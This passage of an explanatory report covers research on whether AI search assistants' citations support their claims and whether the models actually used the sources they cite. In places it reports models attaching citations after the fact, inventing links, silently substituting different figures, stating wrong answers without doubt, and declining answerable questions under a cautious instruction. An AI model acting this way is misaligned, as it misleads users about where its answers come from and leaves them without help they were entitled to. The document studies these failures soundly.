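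These searches were not all about news, either. Just over half were about sport and only 4% were about politics. Google showed an overview for 7.5% of the political searches, about half the overall rate. The claims in those overviews were among the best supported, at 93.7%, but there were only 162 overviews.

### Earlier audits

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues carried out the first large audit of this kind. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search products, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and had 34 people judge the results. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited said only that Webb had confirmed an exoplanet for the first time.

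Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some products copied or closely paraphrased their sources, so the citations were accurate but the answers included material barely related to the question. None of the four products still works as it did then, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

In the second half of 2025, Vykopal and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat with web search, running ChatGPT with both GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used 100 claims from fact-checkers' work on health, climate, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. Some prompts asked the assistant to check the claim, while others came from a user who already believed it. The cited pages supported 86.0% of the claims in Perplexity's answers, 84.5% for GPT-5, 82.8% for GPT-4o and 74.1% for Qwen Chat. Whether the user already believed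 the claim made almost no difference.

Vykopal and colleagues also rated the cited sites for credibility. When only credible sites counted as support, GPT-5's support rate fell from 84.5% to 75.5%, partly because many sites had no rating. In GPT-4o's answers about the war in Ukraine, low-credibility sites supported about 3% of the claims. An assistant that accurately repeats a Russian propaganda site gets a perfect support score, so it is useful to rate the sites separately.

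Vykopal and colleagues' results depend heavily on the scoring program. When they scored the same conversations with FActScore, an older method, about 10% of Perplexity's claims passed, compared with about 64% of GPT-5's. Perplexity fell from first place to far behind both OpenAI models. They explain that FActScore also counts text that can't be verified, such as questions to the user. That can't be the main reason for the drop, because only 11% of the statements in Perplexity's answers were of this kind.

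### Why the rates differ so much

The five audits report support rates from 47% to 89%.

| | Questions | Unit | Compared with | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Search queries, Reddit questions, essay and debate topics | Sentence | Pages cited in the sentence | 51.5% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Claims from fact-checkers | Claim | Excerpts from cited pages | 74% to 86% |
| Webb (Oumi) | Trivia | Claim | Cited passages | 67% |
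| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claim | All pages cited in the answer | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health | Paragraph or bullet point | Pages cited for that paragraph or bullet point | 47.1% (56.7% corrected) |

Differences in the reference set probably explain much of the range. The highest rate comes from the audit that accepted support from anywhere in any cited page, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. Liu and colleagues counted every sentence without its own citation as a failure. Agnoli and colleagues excluded uncited statements from the rate and reported them separately, as 20.8% of all statements.

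The checker in the health audit also read each page in sections of 1,600 tokens (roughly 1,200 words), and a single section had to support the whole sentence. A sentence that combined facts from two pages would fail even if each page supported its part. Liu and colleagues had people consider a sentence's citations together, so the same sentence could pass. For news answers that draw on several outlets, the choice of method could affect the results more than the choice of assistant.

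The topic also makes a difference, but the audits checked different answers with different methods, so they can't show how much. Testing whether AI Overviews are less faithful on health than on trending topics would require using the same method on both.

### Support and accuracy can be unrelated

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether well-supported answers were more accurate. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. An overview's support rate had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

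One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Gemini may have written such advice from its training data and found links afterwards. If so, there is little reason to expect claims supported by the cited pages to be more accurate than unsupported ones. Testing that explanation requires experiments that change or remove the sources.

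However, the accuracy scores are an imperfect measure of truth. Of the accuracy points Overviews lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted and only 11% were for saying something wrong. A support rate doesn't measure omissions, which makes the near-zero correlation less surprising. In Oumi's test, where correctness meant getting one fact right, incorrect answers did have less support.

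How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which used news questions, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of six models but ranked third for accuracy. GPT-5 cited them second most often and ranked fifth for accuracy.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

In all these audits, researchers start with an answer and look for its support. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University started with the articles instead, as reported in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers copied excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

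The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Each query ran only once, few people use these tools to trace quotations, and the products have changed greatly since the test.

This result measures whether AI tools can identify where a text came from (its provenance), although people sometimes cite it as evidence that the tools misreport the news most of the time. The researchers supplied the article's own words and didn't ask what had happened in the story, so the answers contained no account of events to compare with the article. A tool could identify every article correctly and still summarise them badly, or summarise an article faithfully and credit the wrong outlet.

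A cited page can support an answer without being the original article. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three of the ten excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks its crawler. A word-for-word copy supports an answer as well as the original does, and a reader can check it just as easily, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit. If the copy is an older version, an evaluator who compares the answer with the publisher's current article may find departures that the assistant didn't cause. It is therefore better to check claims against the page the answer cites and record separately whether that page is the original.

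An answer can't be checked against the page it cites if the link is broken. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages. Leaving such answers out of the support rate raises the score of a tool that invents its links, but counting them as failures mixes missing evidence with misreporting. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting the share of broken links alongside the support rate.

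## Experiments on whether the model used the source it cites

An assistant might say that a factory fire killed 26 people and link to a newspaper report that gives the same number. The report supports the claim, but the model may have taken the number from another page, or learned it in training, and added the link afterwards. Comparing the answer with the report can't show where the number came from, because the text would be the same in each case.

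*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source *corroborative* if it supports a claim and *contributive* if it influenced the model to make the claim. A source can be one without the other. If the report says the fire injured 26 people and the model misreads this as 26 deaths, the sentence it misread contributed to the claim but doesn't support it.

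### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than the usual meaning of faithfulness, which requires only support. Systems that add links to a finished answer fail the causal condition by design, but it's harder to tell whether a model that writes its citations along with the answer meets it.

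Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. They gave it questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase is no reason to cite a passage, so a model that cites the passage after this change is probably matching words. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

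The last figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added this comparison. When they counted any citation of a passage that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, the rate was 100% without the planted words, because they had selected passages the model already cited. The rate with the planted words was 79% to 90%, so the planted words did not raise it.

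Their main measure avoids this problem by altering passages the model had not cited and counting only citations for the claim being tested. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims in three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

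It's unclear why Command R+ did so much worse. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared, but applying that rule to Qwen would raise its 14% on the same collection of questions to about 23% at most. The models, the instructions and the method of choosing phrases also differed.

Both papers take these results as evidence that models answer first and look for a citation afterwards. But the test changes the citation and leaves the answer unchanged, so it can't show where the answer came from. Qwen may have read about Ledger's role in the right article and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions. That explanation is weak in the Ledger case, because the four planted words don't form a complete statement.

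Rewarding models for correct answers doesn't seem to help. Three search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model with such rewards moved their citations about as often as the original. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) found a similar gap in legal answers. Models usually named the right authority but often gave the same verdict when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one.

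### Removing or changing the source

To find out where an answer came from, an evaluator has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too:

1. Ask the question several times with a fixed set of articles, and record how much the answer varies by itself.
2. Remove one article, or change one fact in it, and leave everything else the same.
3. Ask again the same number of times.
4. Check whether the claim changed more often than it did without the edit.

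In the factory fire example, the evaluator gives the model the newspaper report as its only source. The evaluator changes the death toll in the report from 26 to 31 for one set of runs and leaves out the report for another.

| Answer when the report says 31 | Answer without the report | Likely origin of the "26" in the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | No figure | The report |
| 31 | 26 | The report or training, since the model had both |
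| 26 | 26 | Training |

The original answer would pass a check against the original report in all three cases. In the middle row, changing the report and removing it seem to give opposite results. The model follows the report when the two sources conflict, but it can also answer correctly without the report. An evaluator who ran only the removal test might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the report.

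The edit must also remove other evidence of the original figure. If the altered report still lists 26 names, a model that reads it carefully may count them and answer 26.

The same method can show which sentences in an article mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any possible answer, so an evaluator can measure an effect too small to change the wording. Their program deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability *f* of the original answer each time. It then fits the equation

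$$\log\frac{f}{1-f}\approx b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_dv_d,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much that sentence contributed. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the program can set most weights to zero and needs few trials. For one text of 98 sentences it used 32. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, which removes each sentence in turn and measures how far the model's probabilities shift.

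Removing one source at a time gives misleading results when two sources contain the same information, as often happens in news. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency report of a fire. The model gives the correct death toll with probability 0.9 if it has either paper or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing one paper leaves the probability at 0.9, so each paper gets a score of zero, although removing both would lower the probability to 0.1.

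*Shapley values*, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added. Each newspaper is added first half the time, when it raises the probability by 0.8, and second half the time, when it adds nothing:

$$\tfrac12(0.9-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.9)=0.4.$$

The two papers therefore share the credit equally. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents. It warns that its calculation treats the documents as independent, which is unrealistic when a search retrieved them all for the same question.

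A model may also have learned an article's content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on a set of cybersecurity texts and compared the scores that four attribution methods gave to supplied passages before and after. Three of the methods, including ContextCite, tended to give lower scores after the training. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

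None of the four methods reliably distinguished passages the model had trained on from new ones. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be partly because the test is too demanding. Its labels record whether the model had seen a passage in training, but a model can still read the copy it is given.

### When an article conflicts with what the model learned

The closest real experiment to the factory fire example is *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). One part used 238 questions with numerical answers, taken from Associated Press articles from March 2024. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of them correctly without the article and 97.1% with it, so it needed the article to answer at least 88% of the questions correctly.

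The researchers then multiplied the numbers in the articles by factors from 0.1 to 10, and made similar changes to texts on five other subjects, such as drug doses and sports records. Across all six subjects, GPT-4o gave the altered answer in 61% of cases where it had answered correctly without the text, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. Models were less likely to repeat an altered answer when the change was large. When asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o repeated 45 mg from an altered page, but when the page gave 300 mg, the model returned to its earlier answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong. An evaluator who changed the fire's death toll from 26 to 260 might therefore conclude that the model does not use the article, even though it would have repeated a figure of 31.

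News assistants usually read several pages, which also affects the result. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer for the altered one in 38% of cases, down from 58%.

A newer experiment compares events a model could have learned about in training with later ones. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote false passages in the style of news reports for 3,629 questions about dated events. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer for 42.7% of events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of events after it. The questions in the two groups differed, but all five models tested on both groups accepted false answers more often for the later events. On breaking news, a model probably relies almost entirely on the articles it receives, even when they are wrong.

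Yet ChatGPT named Francis as pope while citing a page that reported his death. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is least likely to change a model's answer when the facts change over time or are in dispute. The results are compatible if the difficulty comes from replacing an old answer. A model has no earlier death toll for a new fire, but its training data may contain thousands of statements that Francis is pope.

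In two older experiments summarised in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models gave the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the passage 96% of the time when it argued fluently for another answer. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

An instruction that sounds cautious can make the same model less accurate on the same passage. Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check whether a passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline. For events before the cutoff, its acceptance of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. The instruction also gave the passage priority over the model's own knowledge, which was often correct.

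Conflict between a source and what the model learned in training has much less effect on some tasks. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Faithfulness to the lists was only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the facts were false. A judge that agreed less well with human readers put the drop at 0.18, three to four times as large. Some outputs were still unfaithful. For example, when a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

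The type of task probably explains much of the difference from *FutureBench*. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicting information reduced performance on every kind of task except those that required no knowledge. Rewording a list and summarising an article both require little knowledge, so a browser summary may be less prone to this problem than an answer to a question.

### Why outsiders can rarely run these tests

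In all these experiments, the researchers controlled what the model read. Someone testing a commercial assistant usually can't. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that companies often don't disclose how their products choose sources, write answers and display citations. As with AI Overviews, the model may have read pages that the answer doesn't cite. An outsider also can't delete a newspaper's report from the web, and most products don't show the probabilities that ContextCite needs. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from supplied text or from training, but these require even more access.

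Asking a live product again after a page has changed is a poor test of whether it used that page. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a study of Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews, found that chance has a large effect on which sources appear from one answer to the next. If a publisher blocks a crawler and its figure disappears from the next answer, the cause may be chance rather than the block. Switching off web search shows what a model can answer from training, but not which page it used when search was on.

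A publisher can test whether a model used its page by adding a harmless invented detail that nobody else has published. It can hardly publish a false death toll for this purpose. Thomas Germain's blog post, which falsely claimed he had won a hot-dog-eating championship, was in effect such a test. Google could only have got the claim from the post or from something that repeated it.

An evaluator can also paste an altered article into a chatbot. This shows how the model handles the article, but it skips the search that would normally determine whether the model received it.

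### When use matters as well as support

Someone who only wants to confirm that the fire killed 26 people can do so with a reliable report that gives the same toll, without knowing where the model got the number.

Where the figure came from matters more if the toll changes. Suppose the newspaper raises it from 26 to 28. An assistant that reads the updated report will probably give the new figure, while one that answers from training may still say 26 and link to a page that now says 28. A support check on the first day would have given both assistants the same score.

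Knowing whether the model used the source also helps people correct mistakes. If a model has misread a sentence, a search of the article for supporting text will find nothing, but removing sentences from the article one by one may reveal which one it misread. The publisher could then make that sentence clearer, or the developer could look for similar failures.

If AI companies pay publishers for contributing to answers, the difference between a source that supports an answer and one the model used could affect what publishers earn. Two proposals would base payment largely on support. *MaxShapley* (2025) scores how well each retrieved source supports the key points of an answer and divides the credit accordingly, which takes less computation than regenerating the answer without each source. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) would also allow payment to outlets that reported a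 fact even if the search didn't retrieve their articles.

Payment based on whether an article supports the answer would help a newspaper whose exclusive reached the model only through another outlet's rewrite. Payment based strictly on use would go to the outlet that published the rewrite, because removing the original from the web afterwards wouldn't change the answer. But payment based on support could also reward outlets that copied the story and added nothing. Paying the newspaper that did the reporting would require knowing who published the fact first, which neither a support check nor a removal test can establish.

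## Quizzes whose answer key comes from a single article

Outsiders who can't control what a live product reads can still ask it for a detail from one article and check whether its answer matches the article's. Marking is easy because each question has only one answer in the key. But the key records what the article reported, so it repeats any mistakes the article made.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots this way over 14 days in February 2026 and published the results in May as *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*.

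### How the quiz worked

Each day a program collected the top articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per service from that day's articles, for a total of 2,100 questions. The six chatbots answered each question with web search on, giving 12,600 answers.

The questions covered details such as figures, names, places and times. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed on VIP Road in Kanpur. Each question had five options. The wrong ones were meant to be "plausible yet article-incorrect", so that a chatbot that found a different article on the same subject would usually pick one.

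Some wrong options reused figures from the BBC article. The BBC reported that the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry* cost "less than C$5m ($3.6m; £2.6m) per episode". The options included C$3.6m and C$2.6m, which are the US dollar and sterling amounts mislabelled as Canadian dollars. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose C$3.6m after finding "$3.6 million" in the *Harvard Independent*. The keyed answer, C$5m, omits "less than", so a strict checker would fail it against the article.

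### High scores, except in Hindi

| | All six services | Hindi only | Answers citing any BBC page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

Four chatbots scored above 90%. Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written itself. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that this gave it an advantage of no more than about one point, but its lead over Grok 4 was only 0.6 points.

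The scores fell when chatbots had to answer without options. On 6 April the researchers asked them 150 new questions both ways. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them, depending on which of three AI judges marked the answers. Suzgun and colleagues report that the models' ranking was the same in both formats, but in their figures Claude ranked second with options (93.3%) and fourth without (about 76%).

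Multiple-choice options help a chatbot by giving it figures to choose between. When asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 worked out about 6,050 per 100,000 people from other data and chose the nearest option, 6,240. That counted as correct, although GPT-5 had not found the figure in the BBC article.

Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots handled less well in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

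Switching off web search cut accuracy on the US & Canada questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would give 20%, so the chatbots could answer many questions from training or by inference. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that they found any report of the event.

Without search, accuracy on the Hindi questions was also close to 60%. Search raised it much less than in English, by as little as 15 points for GPT-5. This suggests that the Hindi questions weren't much harder to answer from memory and that most of the gap arose during the search.

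### Why the wrong answers were wrong

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 38.8% to *retrieval failure*, meaning that the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and 32.7% to *source divergence*, meaning that it found a page on the same subject with different details. They attributed only 3.3% to misreading the right page.

These shares are approximate. All three models assigned the same cause to 54.5% of the errors. For another 9.4%, each model assigned a different cause, so a fixed order of priority determined the label. The models also didn't have access to everything the chatbots had read.

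Another 9.2% of the errors were faults in the form of the answer. GPT-5, for instance, correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but then submitted option A.

### What the answer key certifies

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, built a similar quiz by having GPT-4.1 write about 2,350 questions from one day's news. Human reviewers checked whether a sample of the keyed answers exactly matched the source articles, and all of them did. This shows the key was faithful to the articles, but the reviewers didn't check whether the articles were right.

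The same quiz excludes any question that refers to "the article", so that each question makes sense alone. The remaining questions are about the world, but their answer key still comes from one article, and a chatbot has no way to identify that article.

Some of the BBC questions did name their source. One asked which military specialisations appeared in a soldier's contract "according to the BBC article" on Azerbaijanis fighting for Russia. BBC Russian listed tank division, infantry and grenadier. GPT-5 replaced "grenadier" with "driver", citing another outlet, Kavkaz.Realii. That answer is wrong even if the other outlet had better information, because the question asked what the BBC reported.

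Most of the published examples don't name the BBC. A question from 12 February asked how many people had watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show "according to the report". The keyed answer was 125 million, the figure the BBC had reported. Two days earlier the ratings company Nielsen had put the show's audience at 128.2 million, according to ABC News' *Bad Bunny halftime show viewership announced* (2026). The average for the whole game was 124.9 million, according to 10News' *Super Bowl averages 124.9M viewers in US, Bad Bunny's halftime 128.2 million*, so the BBC had probably used the game's audience for the show. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the Nielsen figure in its reasoning, but that figure wasn't among the options. Both the keyed answer and Gemini's choice of 135 million were false.

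The score also depends on whether the question itself is accurate. In a separate four-day test, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each question of a US & Canada set and added a sixth option for declining to answer. Accuracy across the four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, with GPT-5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. One altered question asked what share of the Project 2025 policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave 53% but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that matched only the number would have chosen 53% and endorsed a false attribution.

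### What share of the world's mariners are Indian?

On 9 February the quiz asked, in Hindi, what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The options were 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%. BBC Hindi had reported 7%, so the answer key was 7%. GPT-5 answered 10% and cited a shipping industry portal. Suzgun and colleagues treat this as a typical case of an English-language source displacing a Hindi one.

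In October 2025, India's Directorate General of Shipping put the country's share at a different figure, about 12%, in *Maritime SheEO Conference* (2025). A chatbot that gave this answer in the quiz would also have been marked wrong.

The *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), from BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, supports the directorate's figure. It estimates that India supplied 311,936 of the world's 2,565,580 seafarers, or 12.2%. The report came out after the February quiz, so no chatbot could have used it. Earlier editions put India's share at 5.2% in 2015 and 6% in 2021, according to News On AIR's *India becomes world's second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026). The BBC's 7% is closer to those older estimates than to the new one.

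The BBC figure may still be right for a different group, since the industry estimate covers certified seafarers available for work and the question was about "working" mariners. But the question had no date, definition or source, so there is little basis for calling 7% correct and 12% an error. GPT-5's 10% matches neither, though it is closer to the official figure than the answer key is.

### Most correct answers cited other outlets

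Three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC, yet Claude answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. Even Grok's BBC citation rate of 28.5% overstates how often it cited the original article, because the rate includes citations of any BBC page.

These figures give a lower limit on how many correct answers linked only to other sites or had no links. Gemini's links pass through a redirect that hides their destination, so it is safer to leave out the two Gemini models. Even if every answer that cited the BBC was correct, at least 91% of the other four chatbots' correct answers cited no BBC page. The chatbots may have read BBC pages without citing them, but the BBC blocks many AI crawlers, so other outlets probably supplied much of the information.

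Suzgun and colleagues accepted a correct answer from any source, and other outlets usually carried the same detail. The complaint that the quiz penalizes chatbots for using other outlets therefore applies only where those outlets' details differed from the source article's.

### English pages and Hindi questions

English Wikipedia was the most cited site for the Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations. The *Hindustan Times*, which publishes in English, received 2.5%, and the Hindi site Aaj Tak received 2.2%. This ranking doesn't show what share of all the cited pages were in English.

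Relying on English pages doesn't always lower accuracy. Accuracy on the Russian questions was 89.9%, even though English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together had 5.4% of citations and RBC, the most cited Russian outlet, had only 2.2%. English coverage of Russian news may be detailed enough to answer most questions, while a crash in Kanpur may appear only in Indian outlets.

The shift to English could happen when the search engine returns pages, or later, when the model chooses among them. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested the second possibility on six open models. They gave each model an English question, several relevant documents and a sentence that one document supported, then recorded which document the model was most likely to cite. They repeated the test with only the supporting document translated out of English.

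Every model chose the right document most often when it was in English. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 86% of the time in English, 77% in French and 69% in Bengali. Some of the drop may come from poor machine translation, and the test didn't include Hindi. But Ki and colleagues also found that models favour documents in the language of the question. For a Hindi question, that preference should favour Hindi pages if the search returns any, so the shift more likely happens in the search.

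Suzgun and colleagues likewise blame the search but don't claim to have isolated the cause. They sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

### Fair alternative or unannounced replacement?

The quiz can seem unfair because the only answer it counts as correct is one newsroom's figure. When asked for the average audience of *Dawson's Creek*, Grok calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose five million. The BBC had reported "about six million", so Grok's answer counted as wrong, although its method was reasonable and its figure may be more accurate.

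Keying the quiz to one article is justified because many of the sources that chatbots used instead addressed a different question. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots gave crude oil imports when asked about total imports, and the number of men playing cricket when asked about all players. In *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Suzgun and Zou add that the chatbots gave little or no sign that the source had changed. Someone who asks in Hindi about a story in the Hindi press can reasonably object if the answer comes from an English page about something slightly different.

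The error counts limit how much the unfairness could matter. If every answer in the source divergence group were accepted as a fair alternative, overall accuracy would rise from 88.1% to 92.0%. Accuracy would rise to about 87% in Hindi and 93% elsewhere, narrowing the gap from nearly 11 points to about six. More than half of the Hindi gap would remain even on this generous assumption, although some fair alternatives may be in other error groups.

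An extra label on each answer would separate the two cases by recording what its cited pages support:

- *Alternative report*: a cited page supports the answer for the same quantity, place and date as the question.
- *Substitution*: a cited page supports the answer, but for a different quantity, place or date.
- *No support*: none of the cited pages supports the answer.

The published examples suggest how this would work, though the labels below rely on the chatbots' own descriptions of their sources.

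| Question | BBC key | Chatbot's answer | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian share of mariners | 7% | 10% (GPT-5) | Alternative report, if the portal counted the same workers |
| Half-time show audience | 125 million | 135 million (Gemini 3 Pro) | Alternative report, but false |
| US tariff revenue last year | $240bn | $320bn (Gemini 3 Pro) | Substitution, because the total included excise duties |
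| People evacuated from Ksar el-Kebir, Morocco | About 180,000 | 10,000 (GPT-5) | No support, because the cited pages gave 50,000 |

The half-time answer shows why evaluators would still need to check separately whether each answer is true, and the tariff question needs the same check. *How Much Revenue Has Been Raised by Tariffs So Far?* (Azzimonti, Titcomb and O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that US customs duties, taxes and fees came to $287bn in 2025. That total covers more than tariffs, so it doesn't prove the BBC wrong, but it is closer to Gemini's answer than to the answer key.

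Evaluators should also record whether the answer mentioned that reports differed. Gemini's tariff answer listed several competing figures before settling on one, which showed readers that the number was disputed. GPT-5's answer about mariners gave a single figure and a link, so a reader who had seen 7% on BBC Hindi would not have learned why the figures differed.

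## Answers that combine several outlets

One newspaper may report the cost of a repair and another its completion date, so a good answer often draws on both. If an evaluator compares that answer with only one of the articles, details from the other will look unsupported. The BBC-based quiz had this problem when a chatbot gave another outlet's figure. Checking the answer against more articles solves this problem, but an answer can also combine accurate reports into a claim that no outlet made and that doesn't follow from them.

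### Five possible reference sets

| Reference set | What the score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The article that the question or answer names | Whether the answer keeps to that article | Facts from other outlets fail |
| Each cited page alone | Whether a reader can confirm a claim by opening one link | Claims that need two pages fail |
| All cited pages together | Whether a reader who opens every link can confirm a claim | A claim passes even if the answer credits the wrong outlet |
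| Everything the assistant retrieved | Whether the model kept to what it was given | Outsiders usually can't see these pages |
| All reporting available at the time | Whether anyone had reported the claim | The set is huge, so weak or mistaken support is easy to find |

The text an answer is compared with should depend on what the user asked. If the user wants a summary of one article, anything from elsewhere is a departure. A user who asks why a bridge is closed probably doesn't care which outlet supplied each fact, so it is better to compare that answer with the pages it cites.

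It isn't always clear which pages an answer cites. The EBU reports that when the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, the answer listed 19 links but referred to only three of them. Counting all 19 as citations would make it easier to find support for a claim, but a reader wouldn't know which page to check. It seems fairer to count only the three and treat the rest as pages the assistant may have retrieved.

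Published scoring methods check answers against different sets of sources. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) compares three of these methods. ALCE joins all the pages that a sentence cites and tests whether together they support it. ARGUE tests the sentence against each cited page separately. RAGAS ignores citations and compares each claim with everything the system retrieved. In *MedCite* (2025), which covers medical answers, annotators judge a statement's citations together for recall and one at a time for precision.

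### An answer with eight claims

In an invented example, article A reports that the Mill Bridge closed on 3 March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. It adds that the bridge carries 12,000 vehicles a day and will stay closed until 14 April. Article B, from another outlet, reports that repairs will cost £4 million and that the diversion adds 25 minutes to a journey. It also mentions that the city marathon is on 30 March. An assistant reads both and answers:

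> The Mill Bridge closed on 3 March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. It carries 12,000 vehicles a day and will stay closed until 14 April, so it will be shut on the day of the city marathon. Repairs will cost £4 million, and the diversion adds 25 minutes to a journey. The bridge opened in 1931.

| Claim | Against A | Against A or B, one at a time | Against A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
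| The bridge closed on 3 March | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Engineers found cracks in two supports | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| It carries 12,000 vehicles a day | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| It will stay closed until 14 April | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Repairs will cost £4 million | Unverifiable | Supported | Supported |
| The diversion adds 25 minutes | Unverifiable | Supported | Supported |
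| It will be shut on marathon day | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Supported |
| It opened in 1931 | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |
| **Support rate** | **50%** | **75%** | **87.5%** |

The same answer therefore has a divergence of 50%, 25% or 12.5%. If a third paper had printed the opening date, checking the answer against all available reporting would give a divergence of zero.

If the answer had credited the £4 million to article A, that would be an attribution error. The assistant wouldn't have invented the figure, because B reported it, and the figure may well be right. The joint support rate would still be 87.5%. To catch the error, an evaluator has to check the claim that repairs will cost £4 million separately from the claim that A reported it.

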